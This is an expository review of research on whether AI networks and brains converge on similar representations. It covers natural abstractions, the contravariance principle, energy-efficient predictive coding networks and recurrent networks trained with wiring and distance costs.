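The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same concepts. According to the *Natural Abstraction* page on the online forum LessWrong, for most systems, the information that matters far away has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. These low-dimensional summaries are the concepts people typically use. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in their review and critique *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction but not the movement of each hair, because noise washes out the effects of single hairs before they could reach the mouse.

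Wentworth's telephone theorem formalises this for a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the first variable never increases along the chain and cannot fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Whatever remains in the limit must pass from link to link without loss. Suppose each link copies a bit and flips it 10% of the time. After one link, the copy carries 0.53 bits of information about the original, and after ten links it carries 0.008. A bit that never flips would still carry 1 bit after ten links. This noise is in the world, so the environment determines which information survives.

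How much information survives also depends on the observer's distance. Chan and colleagues point out that a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. The theorem covers only the limit of infinite distance, whereas most useful concepts apply at ordinary distances.

Information that travels far also tends to appear in many places at once. Any small patch of a gear reveals its rotational speed, and any chunk of a gas in equilibrium reveals its temperature. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned this into a definition. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. It is natural for two observables, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

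- mediation: given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent;
- redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

Suppose X₁ consists of a bit s and a random bit n₁, while X₂ consists of the same s and another random bit n₂. Then s is a natural latent. If X₁ and X₂ were instead single bits that agreed 90% of the time, there would be no exact natural latent, because no shared value could be determined with certainty from each bit alone.

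Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation. They prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when hers is natural. If it is natural, Alice can work it out from either observable alone. Everything X₁ and X₂ have in common passes through Bob's latent, so his latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each satisfies mediation trivially, so the guarantee holds only if Alice could work out her latent from either one.

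The proof allows for small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about which side won the first is 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that, given the coin's bias, this uncertainty is at most about 0.12 bits.

But the theorem does not guarantee that Alice and Bob represent the world the same way. In the example with bits, Bob's latent could be s together with n₁. Alice's s is a function of that, as the theorem requires, but Bob's latent also contains a detail that hers lacks. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that systems with limited bandwidth will often use natural latents, which would give Bob a reason to drop n₁. Without that limit, Bob's concept can still be translated into Alice's, but there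 is no reason to expect the two to be the same.

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Chan and colleagues describe two particles whose positions are always both positive or both negative. The two positions contain redundant information, but the centre of mass and the distance between the particles do not, and physicists use both descriptions. In his own summary, Wentworth treats it as an empirical finding that we can choose chunks of the world with low-dimensional summaries. People and cameras both divide a scene by place and time, which makes agreement easier, but a system with very different sensors might divide it differently.

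Chan and colleagues also object that information theory doesn't account for how a system encodes information. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If two systems held the same information, but one had it scrambled by such a function, nobody could read the scrambled version, and the two would not have similar representations in any useful sense.

In 2023, Chan and colleagues also found no theorem showing that many systems learn the same abstractions, or that the summaries are low-dimensional. Wentworth largely accepted this and conceded that conserved information may not be low-dimensional in general. His later paper with Lorell proves the translation result and gives error bounds, but it still assumes the shared division into observables.

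### Hard tasks and small networks

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins developed the argument from many tasks into the contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer solutions. For example, far fewer kinds of network can sort photographs into a thousand categories than can tell a circle from a square on a grey background. If "harder" means that every solution to the harder task also solves the easier one, the principle is true by definition.

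However, a smaller set of solutions is not necessarily more uniform. If an easy task has a hundred similar solutions and one very different one, a harder task might leave only the different one and one of the similar ones, which would have little in common.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, tried to close this gap with theorems about layered networks. In the simplest case, each unit passes on its preactivation if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so its output has a kink where the preactivation crosses zero. A linear map from one network to another can stretch and mix activity but cannot remove a kink that affects the next layer. If linear maps match two networks at two successive layers, the units whose kinks affect the next layer must correspond one to one. Yamins and Nayebi then worked backwards from the last layer. If the networks match there, they must match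 unit by unit in the layer before, and so on towards the input.

The backward argument holds only for minimal networks, which have no redundant units. Even then it has exceptions, though these are provably extremely rare among all possible weights. It is an open question whether training steers networks towards them.

Where two successive layers match, the share of a layer's units guaranteed to correspond is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the minimum number of units whose kinks the task requires at a given accuracy. If a task needs 300 units and the layer has 400, at least 75% must correspond. In a layer of 4,000, the guarantee falls to 7.5%. Extra capacity therefore weakens the guarantee, whereas Huh and colleagues expect extra capacity to make models converge. Yamins and Nayebi reply that real networks probably use a good share of their units, because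 language models keep improving as they grow. They speculate that brains are close to minimal because this saves energy. If so, the theorem applies to brains because of a physical constraint.

Two networks can have matching units but different similarity matrices, because a unit that one network copies ten times counts ten times as much in that network's similarities. Yamins and Nayebi show how to remove such effects before comparing networks. A penalty on active units would also remove them, by discouraging redundant copies.

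The principle also differs from the Platonic hypothesis because it concerns two solutions to the same task, whereas Huh and colleagues expect agreement between networks trained on different tasks in the same world. It is therefore a claim about a shared objective, and nobody can state the brain's objective as precisely as a network's. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative*, a 2025 preprint, predicts that shared images, tasks and architecture matter, but that networks should also resemble brains more when limits on the system penalize patching over its failures.

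In 2020, Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein proposed a view they called direct fit, which does not require minimal networks or simple solutions. They argued that brains and artificial networks both have enormous numbers of adjustable connections and fit them directly to dense samples of the world, without extracting its underlying rules. Most new cases fall between familiar ones, so interpolation is enough for everyday success, but it fails far outside the samples.

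Interpolation still requires a mild limit on how fast a system's answers can change. Suppose two systems give the same correct answers at samples spaced h apart along a line, and neither system's answers change with a slope steeper than L. Between samples, their answers can differ by at most L × h, which is 0.2 for a slope of 2 and a spacing of 0.1. Sampling twice as densely lowers this bound as much as halving the slope limit, so richer experience can substitute for a stricter limit. But this argument applies only to answers, and the linear network above showed that identical answers don't determine the internal similarities. Direct fit can therefore explain why people and AI systems behave alike on familiar inputs, but it doesn't imply that they represent those inputs alike.

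### What a shared representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if two systems treat the same inputs as alike, this agreement would not settle what their internal states are about. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a certain pattern of activity occurs when an animal sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The pattern could mean "dog", in which case the animal is mistaken about the horse, or it could mean "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case there is no mistake. Correlation between the pattern and its causes can't be used to tell which reading is right, and a similarity matrix contains only correlations of this kind. Two networks might agree perfectly because both confuse dogs with badly lit horses.

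The objection applies to the further claim that systems converge on reality, not to representational convergence itself. Landau and Keren accept that models may converge on a shared statistical model of the structure behind their observations, which they regard as the more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis. Huh and colleagues allow this reading, since they define an "event" as any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning required. The derivation from co-occurrence works equally well either way. But Huh and colleagues also link their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth, and to support that link they would need to explain what the states are about.

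According to one family of theories, a state is about whatever it has the function of helping the system respond to. Older versions derive that function from evolution, which would exclude AI systems. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's account, in which learning from success and failure can also establish a function. The contravariance theorems partly address function, because they count only units whose activity affects later processing, but they don't identify which feature of the world a unit has the function of tracking.

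Natural latents suggest another partial answer. Suppose someone sees the same animal once at dusk and once at noon. Both views depend on the animal, but the poor light affects only the first, so the animal is a candidate for the natural latent and the lighting is not. If both views are from the same dusk, they also share the lighting, and it is again unclear whether the animal is a dog or a badly lit horse.

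## Networks trained to save energy

According to predictive coding, the brain suppresses input that it expects. A shared environment could explain why brains and AI systems distinguish the same things, but it doesn't explain this suppression, because a system can predict the next image and still respond to it at full strength. A limited energy supply might explain it. To test this, researchers train networks to use little energy, without building in separate machinery for prediction, and then look for signs of predictive coding.

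### Digits in numerical order

Abdullahi Ali, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* (2022). They showed sequences of ten handwritten digits to recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another. Each sequence started at a random digit and continued in numerical order, with zero after nine. The handwriting varied from image to image, so a network could learn to predict which digit came next but not its exact shape.

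The network had 784 units, one for each pixel. At each step t it computed

aₜ = xₜ + W hₜ₋₁

hₜ = max(0, aₜ)

Here x is the image, W the table of connections between units, h the units' outputs, and a their preactivations. The term W hₜ₋₁ is the feedback the units receive from one another's previous outputs. Training adjusted only W and minimised only the average of |aₜ| over all units and steps.

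The network had no other task, such as naming the digit. Normative models usually add energy use to a task loss L as a penalty C, but here energy use was the whole loss. The network could have minimized this loss by ignoring the images. Ali and colleagues prevented this by fixing the input connections, so that each pixel always drove its unit in proportion to its brightness. The network could then lower its loss only by sending feedback that cancelled the image.

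### Why the penalty falls on preactivation

A penalty on a unit's output covers the energy used by its spikes but not the larger share used by synapses. If a pixel gives a unit an input of 0.8, feedback of −0.8 brings the output to zero, but so does feedback of −5, which needs much stronger connections. The output penalty is the same in both cases. The preactivation, which is the sum of the input and the feedback, is 0 in the first case and −4.2 in the second, so a penalty on its absolute value favours feedback that just cancels the input.

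The loss also discourages large weights that cancel each other, provided there is some noise. Suppose a unit receives feedback from two others, each with an output of 1. Weights of −0.4 and −0.4 give a total of −0.8, and so do weights of 4 and −4.8. If both outputs fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the feedback has a standard deviation of 0.06 with the small weights and 0.62 with the large ones. These fluctuations push the preactivation away from zero, so the small weights have the lower loss.

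Ali and colleagues scored each network's energy use separately from its loss. The score gave a weight of one third to the units' outputs and two thirds to synaptic transmission, which they calculated from the outputs and the absolute strengths of the connections. Networks trained to minimise output alone were much less active than those trained to minimise preactivation, but they used more energy in total because of their strong inhibitory connections. Varying the weight on outputs from zero to ten times as much did not significantly change the result.

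A third group of networks minimised output plus a penalty on weight size. Ali and colleagues chose the strength of this penalty to bring their energy use as close as possible to that of the preactivation networks. The third group could reach similar energy use, but did so through broad inhibition, without sharp predictions of the next digit. Low energy use was therefore not enough to produce predictive coding, even with the same images and architecture. The form of the penalty also mattered, as in lateral predictive coding, where squared and absolute energy costs gave different networks.

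### Prediction units and error units

In the networks trained on preactivation, the feedback formed a rough negative image of the next digit, which became more precise as the sequence went on. Ali and colleagues then looked for the two separate types of cell that predictive coding theories propose, prediction cells and error cells.

Training pushed every unit's preactivation towards zero. A unit that stayed clearly above or below zero for some digit used energy, so Ali and colleagues reasoned that it must have a function that justified this. They called these prediction units and found about 17 per network. To find error units, they replaced the second-to-last digit in a sequence with a wrong one and looked for units whose responses changed, finding about 552. The prediction units were mostly at the edges of the image, where the pixels are nearly always black and so rarely disturb a unit's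 activity.

The labels depend on statistical thresholds, but silencing the prediction units can test their function. Without these units, a network's energy use still fell after the first image but then stopped falling. Its feedback stayed close to the median of all the digit images, which is the best guess for a network that cannot keep track of its place in the sequence. Silencing the same number of other units had little effect. The early fall came from error units inhibiting one another directly, which takes one step, whereas a signal through a prediction unit and back takes two.

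Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, shown in a fixed class order beginning with aeroplanes, cars and birds. Each network had 3,072 units but developed only about 2 prediction units and 179 error units, with large differences between networks. They attribute the smaller numbers to the photographs, which have no permanently dark pixels. Silencing the prediction units again stopped energy use from falling over the sequence.

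### Eye movements over natural scenes

People move their eyes about three times a second, and each movement changes the image on the retina. Neuroscientists think the brain uses a copy of the movement command, called an efference copy, to anticipate the new image. In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) asked whether this ability could also come from saving energy.

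They used photographs of everyday scenes and a model of human gaze to generate sequences of seven fixations, the points where the eyes rest. At each fixation, the network received a grey-scale crop covering a quarter of the scene's area, and then the direction and distance of the next eye movement. It had an input layer with fixed connections to the pixels and two hidden layers of 2,048 units each. The loss was again the average absolute preactivation.

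On scenes it had never seen, the network sent inhibitory feedback that roughly matched the next crop. Its loss was lower than if it had subtracted the average brightness, the average crop, the average image at that location, or the previous crop. Loss was also higher for an otherwise identical network trained without eye-movement signals and for a network with a 56% smaller field of view, whose successive crops overlapped less. The network with the smaller field of view still had a lower loss than all the other controls.

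The eye-movement signals gave each movement relative to the current fixation, but Nortmann and colleagues could read the current position within the scene from a fitted weighted sum of the hidden units' activity. This accounted for 91% of the variance in horizontal position and 93% in vertical position. All sequences started at the centre of the scene, so the network could compute its position by adding up the movements. The loss did not directly reward computing this sum, but the network can use it to predict which part of the scene comes next.

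A small group of units carried most of this code. Nortmann and colleagues silenced the 22 units, out of 4,096, that contributed most to the position readout. The network's loss rose until it was no better than that of the network trained without eye-movement signals. The correlation between the feedback and the ideal inhibition for the next crop fell from 0.46 to 0.05, and the network inhibited the current crop instead. Silencing 22 random units made no notable difference.

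They also trained the same architecture for two other objectives. One version learned to name the objects in each scene. The other learned contrastively, by making its activity similar for moments close together in one sequence and different for crops from other scenes. Both used more energy, as expected, because neither loss penalised energy use. More informatively, neither developed a readable code for position in the scene, although both had the same kind of input as the energy-saving network.

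Neither recognising objects nor keeping activity stable over time rewards a network for anticipating the next crop. A network trained only to predict the next crop might also keep track of its position. The comparison therefore separates the effect of saving energy from the effects of those two objectives, but not from that of prediction.

### Spiking neurons with and without an energy penalty

The networks that Ali and colleagues analysed were trained only to reduce energy use, so removing the energy term would leave them with nothing to learn. In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) could remove it because their networks were also trained to classify single handwritten digits. The units in these networks send discrete spikes, as neurons do, and each has two compartments, one for signals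 coming up from the input and one for feedback from higher layers. The energy penalty is the difference between the voltages of the two compartments, averaged over all units.

Networks with this penalty sent fewer spikes and had smaller weights than those without it, but misclassified slightly more digits (2.41% against 1.83%). For the other comparisons, Zhang and colleagues used one network of each kind, taking the one without the penalty from an earlier stage of training so that its accuracy matched the other's. Accuracy was therefore unlikely to explain the differences between the two networks.

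They then fixed the output layer to a digit class, as if the network expected that digit, and showed it half of an image. The network with the penalty filled in the missing half in its internal activity and produced recognisable digits even with no image. The network without the penalty did neither. The network with the penalty also showed a larger difference between its responses to images that matched the expected class and images that contradicted it, especially in the highest layer. This difference was qualitatively similar to recordings from animals.

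These networks did not reproduce the circuit that Ali and colleagues found. Their predictions were excitatory, and they had no separate prediction and error units. Zhang and colleagues explain this mainly by the energy measure and the design of the networks. Cancelling the input minimizes energy measured as preactivation, while matching feedback to the input minimizes energy measured as the voltage difference. They suggest that the cortex may use both. If so, knowing that brains save energy is not enough to predict which circuit a neuroscientist should find, because the prediction also depends on what uses the energy and how the neurons are connected.

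### What the energy term and the inputs each contribute

Energy costs favor weaker responses. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* explains that adding an energy cost shifts a single neuron's most informative response curve towards lower firing rates. What a recurrent network can predict about its input determines which responses it can suppress and when.

An example with one pixel separates the effect of prediction from that of constant feedback. Suppose three images repeat in a fixed cycle, and the pixel is bright (1) in two of them and dark (0) in the third. Without feedback, its unit has an average absolute preactivation of 0.67. A network that has learned the cycle can cancel the pixel only when it is bright, which reduces the average to 0. If the images came in random order, past images would give no information about the next one, so the best feedback would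 be constant. The constant that minimises the average absolute difference from the pixel's values is their median, 1, which leaves an average of 0.33.

If the images came in random order, the network would therefore still suppress some input, but it would subtract the same typical image each time. A pixel that is bright in only one of the three images has a median of 0, so the network would not suppress it. The energy term is the same for ordered and random images, so the order determines whether the network learns a prediction or a fixed subtraction.

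The main results that Ali and colleagues report do not include the obvious control, which is to train the same network on randomly ordered digits. Silencing the prediction units is a partial substitute, since the damaged networks went back to subtracting something like the median image, as the calculation predicts for a random sequence. The order of the digit classes was also arbitrary, so the network could only have learned it from the training sequences. The fixed order therefore explains why the suppression was specific to the next digit.

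Nortmann and colleagues included a control in which they shuffled the eye-movement signals but kept the order of the crops. The loss rose, so the trained network relied on the link between a movement and the view that followed it. Because they shuffled the signals only during testing, this control doesn't show what a network would learn in a world without that link. Their network trained without eye-movement signals is a closer test. They trained it with the same energy loss, but it had less information about the next view, and its suppression was less effective.

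Zhang and colleagues used single images, so their networks had no order to learn. The feedback could instead predict the typical appearance of each digit, which is also a regularity of the inputs. Without the energy penalty, these predictions disappeared even though the digits were the same. Together, the experiments suggest that both causes are necessary for predictive coding in these networks, but no single experiment varied both the energy penalty and the predictability of the training data.

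### Prediction under another name

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their energy loss is closely tied to prediction. If the network's prediction of the image is defined as the negative of its feedback, the loss is the average of

|image − prediction|

The loss is an ordinary prediction error, so a network that minimises it will learn to predict. On this view, we would expect energy-saving networks to develop predictions, and calling the loss "energy" does not change the mathematics.

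They reply that, besides prediction, predictive coding proposes distinct groups of units for predictions and errors that interact in a hierarchy, and that nothing in the loss requires this. This is a reasonable point about the groups. But a network of the same design trained to predict would have the same loss, and so presumably the same groups, which means the groups are not evidence that energy is the cause.

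The energy penalty helps explain why the network subtracts its predictions from its own activity. A network trained only to forecast could keep its forecast in a separate output and still respond to expected images at full strength. An energy penalty rewards the forecast only if it reduces activity. However, in Ali and colleagues' networks, the feedback always adds directly to the input, so the architecture also partly explains the subtraction.

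The same problem is more serious for the spiking networks because their energy term directly compares signals from below with feedback from above. Zhang and colleagues point out that the term also reduced spikes and synaptic weights, which makes it a valid stand-in for energy use. But they suggest that the network may learn to predict because the term carries information about the mismatch, and that a term that only counted spikes might not have the same effect. If they are right, a network could save energy without learning to predict.

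Another objection is that the inputs were simple. Ali and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and expect natural video to give very similar results, because it is also predictable from one moment to the next. The eye-movement study partly supports this with natural scenes, but it used still photographs and simulated gaze. It also trained the network with a version of back-propagation that the researchers consider biologically implausible. Zhang and colleagues used a different learning method, but it also needs a signal that spans the whole network.

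### Whether predictive coding saves energy in real neurons

Preactivation is a net sum, so it can be low even when a neuron uses energy on opposing inputs that cancel each other. *The meaning of spikes from the neuron’s point of view* describes how sodium, potassium and chloride flows in neurons tend to increase together, largely cancelling each other's effect on the voltage but still using a large amount of energy. When an inhibitory input of 0.8 cancels an excitatory input of 0.8, the preactivation falls from 0.8 to 0, but the total input doubles to 1.6. Inhibition then saves energy only if the spikes and synaptic signals it prevents would have used more energy than the inhibition itself.

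The energy score that Ali and colleagues used captures part of the energy that inhibition itself uses, because it includes the absolute strength of inhibitory connections. The score fell as the networks began to predict, so by that measure inhibition saved more energy than it used. Whether this would hold in a brain depends on how much energy inhibition uses there and on other demands that the score omits, such as maintaining long connections. Boominathan and Pitkow's model also suggests that sending predictions can be wasteful if the channel that carries them is too noisy or uses too much energy.

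In their survey *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks*, N'dri, Gebhardt and colleagues (2024) call the question "still a matter of debate". Jochen Triesch, a co-author, has since worked on a network in which inhibitory connections learn to suppress predictable spikes. FIAS (2025), the Frankfurt institute where he works, reports that the network reproduces several findings from the visual cortex and saves a significant amount of energy when recognising gestures and handwritten digits, without a severe loss of accuracy. This is the institute's own account, and it shows that predictive inhibition can save energy in an artificial network, whose energy use differs from that of a cortex.

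The evidence from brains is also disputed. Price and Gavornik list recordings that contradict predictive coding among the main criticisms of the theory. Kietzmann, who worked on both preactivation studies, called the evidence from human brain imaging "super-implicit, indirect" in Quanta Magazine's *To be energy efficient brains predict their perceptions* (2021). Trained networks cannot settle whether real neurons suppress predictable input to save energy. Experiments that change an animal's energy supply, such as those on food-restricted mice, address energy use more directly.

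N'dri and colleagues add that the best code depends on what the animal has to do with it. Suppressing predictable input can reduce the energy needed to represent a stimulus, but it does not help with tasks that require holding information in memory. The 17 prediction units and the 22 position units both stayed active under a loss that penalised their activity, which illustrates this on a small scale. A brain has many more reasons to keep neurons active than these networks do, so it may suppress much less of what it can predict.

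## Networks trained with a cost on wiring and distance

The energy-saving networks were penalised for their activity, regardless of how long their connections were. In a brain, a longer connection takes more material and energy to build and maintain, and its signals arrive later. Modellers can approximate this constraint by giving every unit a position and penalising longer connections more heavily. Networks trained this way develop some of the brain's wiring patterns, but there is much less evidence that the penalty also makes their representations more like the brain's.

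### Recurrent networks with units in space

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, introduced a recurrent network that minimises

L + λ Σᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ

L is the task loss, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between units i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and gᵢⱼ is their communicability. The sum takes the place of the cost term C in a normative model.

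In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) placed 100 units at evenly spaced points in a 5 × 5 × 4 box. If neighbours are one step apart, opposite corners are 6.4 steps apart, so, ignoring communicability, the penalty on a given weight is 6.4 times as large between opposite corners as between neighbours.

Communicability measures how easily activity could spread between two units along all possible routes, including indirect ones. To calculate it, divide each weight by the square root of the product of the two units' total connection strengths, and call the resulting table M. The table of communicabilities is then

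G = exp(M) = I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …

where I is the identity matrix and the k-th power of M adds up all routes of k steps. Longer routes count for less because the divisors grow.

In a row of three units spaced one step apart, with a connection of weight 1 between each pair of neighbours, the neighbours have a communicability of 0.83. The two end units have no direct connection, but the route through the middle unit gives them a communicability of 0.27. A penalty on distance alone would be 2 per unit of weight for a new connection between the end units, and 1 for a connection between neighbours. Multiplying distance by communicability changes these penalties to 2 × 0.27 = 0.54 while the new connection is still weak, and 0.83 for neighbours. If the new connection grows as strong as the others, its communicability rises to 0.70 and its penalty to 1.41. The combined penalty is therefore low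 for a weak long connection between units that otherwise communicate poorly, and higher for a strong long one.

The task was a simplified maze problem. For 20 time steps, the network received a goal in one of the four corners of a 3 × 3 grid. After a delay of 10 steps, it received two options for 20 steps and had to choose the one closer to the goal. Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with the full penalty, raising λ gradually from one network to the next. They trained another 1,000 with the sparsity penalty λ Σ |wᵢⱼ|, which penalizes weight magnitude but ignores distance. The networks they present could reach over 90% accuracy.

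Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues found that the spatial networks solved a maze task with modular, small-world wiring. A modular network has groups of units with many connections inside each group and few between groups. In a small-world network, units cluster locally, but any two are only a few steps apart. Units with similar functions were near one another, and single units showed mixed selectivity, responding to combinations of task variables. According to the University of Cambridge announcement of the study, one unit might encode several locations in the maze, and some units became highly connected hubs.

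The plain sparsity control had the same task and inputs as the spatial networks, so their extra modularity comes from distance and communicability. Natural environment statistics cannot explain it, because the inputs were abstract codes for grid positions. The task may still matter. In the same announcement, Achterberg said that the structure exists because it helps with the "specific brain-like challenges" the network faces.

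### What kind of modules, and in networks of what size

Sheeran and colleagues found that the sparsity penalty also produced modules, though less pronounced ones. To compare the two kinds of modular network, they calculated the entropy of the weights, which is high when many connections share the total weight evenly and low when a few connections hold most of it. Four connections with equal shares have an entropy of 2 bits. If one holds 85% and the others 5% each, the entropy is 0.85 bits. Among the spatial networks, the more modular ones had lower entropy, whereas modular networks with the sparsity penalty had high entropy.

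The reason is probably that many different groupings of units into modules satisfy a sparsity penalty equally well, while a distance penalty favours groupings whose members are close together. In the spatial networks, a connection's share of the weight correlated with its length at −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end. Networks with the distance penalty but not the communicability term had the lowest entropy. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) let networks learn the positions of their units, and those with a distance penalty again reached the lowest entropy, so the effect does not depend on a fixed grid.

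The result also held when Sheeran and colleagues trained 100 spiking networks per group to recognise spoken digits. Because the task and inputs were different, this strengthens the case that the penalty causes this kind of modularity. In both cases the cost also changed the networks' dynamics. The distance between two units is the same in both directions, so strong short connections tended to become symmetric. Feedback in a symmetric network can strengthen or weaken a pattern of activity but cannot rotate it through a cycle of other patterns. A cost on wiring can therefore affect how a network computes, as well as where its connections run.

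Aslan and Nitschke (2025), in *Paying the Price for Reach*, trained networks of 50, 100 and 200 units to decide which foods were safe to eat in each season. They used the same form of penalty, with 20 runs for each combination of network size and penalty strength λ. Stronger penalties made the 100-unit and 200-unit networks more modular, with scores reaching about 0.15 to 0.18. The 50-unit networks already scored about 0.26 at weak penalties, and their modularity fell and then rose as λ increased, so high modularity is not a reliable sign of a strong wiring cost.

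Average accuracy stayed at or above 0.88 throughout, and differences between network sizes were not statistically significant at any λ. Aslan and Nitschke recommend a λ between 0.05 and 0.10 and conclude that larger networks need weaker penalties. But the penalty is a sum over all pairs of units, and the smallest network has 2,500 pairs while the largest has 40,000. The same λ may not constrain both equally, so part of the size effect could come from how the penalty is calculated. All of these networks are far smaller than modern AI systems.

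### Real cortical positions

Brains do not simply minimise wiring length. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*, calculated that rearranging 95 areas of the macaque cortex could shorten the wiring among them by 32%. They attribute the brain's short processing paths to its long-distance connections. A realistic model therefore has to balance a wiring cost against another objective, which for the networks in this section is the task loss.

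The form of the distance penalty also affects whether a network's connections resemble the brain's. Sevenster, Thrivikraman and colleagues (2025), in *Cortically-Embedded RNNs for integration of cortex-wide neuroscience data*, placed units at the positions of macaque or human cortical areas and trained single networks on many cognitive tasks. Many of the networks scored above 95%. In both species' brains, connection strength decays roughly exponentially with distance. The networks reproduced this decay when the penalty grew with the square of each weight, but not when it was proportional to the weight's size, as in the 2023 study.

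The squared penalty leaves a tail of long, weak connections that the proportional penalty removes. Suppose the task loss for one connection is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at a weight of 1, and let λ be 0.1. Adding the proportional penalty λd|w| gives a weight of 1 − 0.1d, and adding the squared penalty λdw² gives 1/(1 + 0.2d). Both weights are 0.5 at distance 5, but at distance 10 the proportional penalty gives zero and the squared penalty gives 0.33. Neither weight falls exponentially with distance.

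*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven variants of a 312-unit network, using measurements from a mouse's visual cortex in which other researchers had recorded and reconstructed the same neurons. Some variants used the real neurons' positions and others used a grid. Some started from weights based on how strongly the real neurons' responses correlated, and others from random weights. The table gives mean accuracy over 20 runs for five variants. All but the first include distance and communicability in the penalty.

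| Starting weights | Positions | Goal task | Judging a noisy direction | Respond or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.63 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Random | Grid | 0.62 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Random | Real | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| From recordings | Real | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| From recordings, shuffled | Real | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Real neuron positions helped with two tasks even when the starting weights were random. Shakiba and colleagues found that the recorded correlations between neurons gave the largest gain overall, but these are not a wiring cost. They come from responses to film clips and moving patterns, so they could reflect what the mouse saw. However, shuffling them among the pairs of neurons did not reduce accuracy, so the gain did not depend on which neurons responded together. Drawing new values from the same distribution did reduce accuracy,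 which is hard to reconcile with the shuffling result.

The plain networks are also a weak baseline, because after only ten passes through the training data they performed at chance on a simple choice between responding and withholding a response. The gains from biological settings may therefore reflect faster training rather than a better final solution. One variant reached 0.985 on the goal task without becoming strongly modular, so these tasks do not require brain-like modules.

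### Predicting activity in human brains

Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, compared networks with measurements of human brain activity. Each network had 100 units, one for each region of the left hemisphere. It received a sample stimulus and then three test stimuli, and had to respond only to the one that matched the sample. Beyh and colleagues trained 100 networks of each of three kinds:

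- unconstrained networks;
- masked networks, in which input entered only through visual regions and output left only through a set of association regions;
- geometric networks, which had the same mask and a penalty that favoured stronger connections between nearby regions.

The geometric penalty was λ(1 − r + ‖W‖²/n), where r is the correlation between the weights and the closeness of the regions and n is the number of units. It favors larger weights between closer regions instead of penalizing total wiring length, so it is only loosely a wiring cost.

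The unconstrained networks reached 92% accuracy, the masked networks 74%, and the geometric networks 76%. The mask accounts for the loss, since adding geometry to it did not reduce accuracy further. Geometry also cut the training needed to reach a stable level from about 21,000 steps to 12,000.

Beyh and colleagues then took the five main patterns of activity in each network and measured how much they captured of the brain activity of 100 people doing a different memory task in a scanner. Only the patterns from the geometric networks captured more than five random patterns did, by 5.5 standard deviations on average.

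The failure of the unconstrained networks is not very informative, because nothing in their training tied a unit to a particular region. Relabelling their units would change the score without affecting the task. A better control is a network with the wrong geometry. Beyh and colleagues rotated the map of regions in 200 ways, which kept neighbours together but moved them to the wrong places, and retrained the networks each time. These networks still beat random patterns, by 3.4 standard deviations on average, but none of the rotated maps did as well as the true one. A smooth layout therefore accounts for much of the prediction, and the true arrangement of regions accounts for the rest.

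Learning the task was also necessary for prediction. Early in training, the weights already followed the brain's geometry closely, but prediction was near chance. It improved with further training, and the weights later moved partly away from the geometry. When Beyh and colleagues fed the trained networks random noise, most of the predictive activity remained, but task inputs produced some that noise did not.

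They conclude that geometry limits which patterns of activity are possible, and that inputs determine which of these occur. But the noise test changed only the inputs to a trained network, so it does not show what networks would learn from inputs with different statistics. The score also depends on where activity occurs, so it is more evidence about the layout of activity than about which stimuli a brain and a network represent as similar.

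### Maps on the surface of the visual cortex

In the primary visual cortex of many mammals, neurons that prefer similar edge angles sit close together, and the preferred angle changes gradually across the surface. Further along the visual pathway, some patches respond mainly to faces and others to places. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) notes that Koulakov and Chklovskii reproduced the angle maps in 2001 with a simple model that minimises wiring, and tests whether the same principle could produce face patches in deep networks.

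*Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) points out that modellers can minimise wiring only if they know which cells should connect. They usually assume that cells with similar preferences connect most, so the shortest wiring puts similar cells side by side. Because this calculation takes the preferences as given, it can explain why cells that prefer vertical edges are neighbours, but not why some cells prefer edges.

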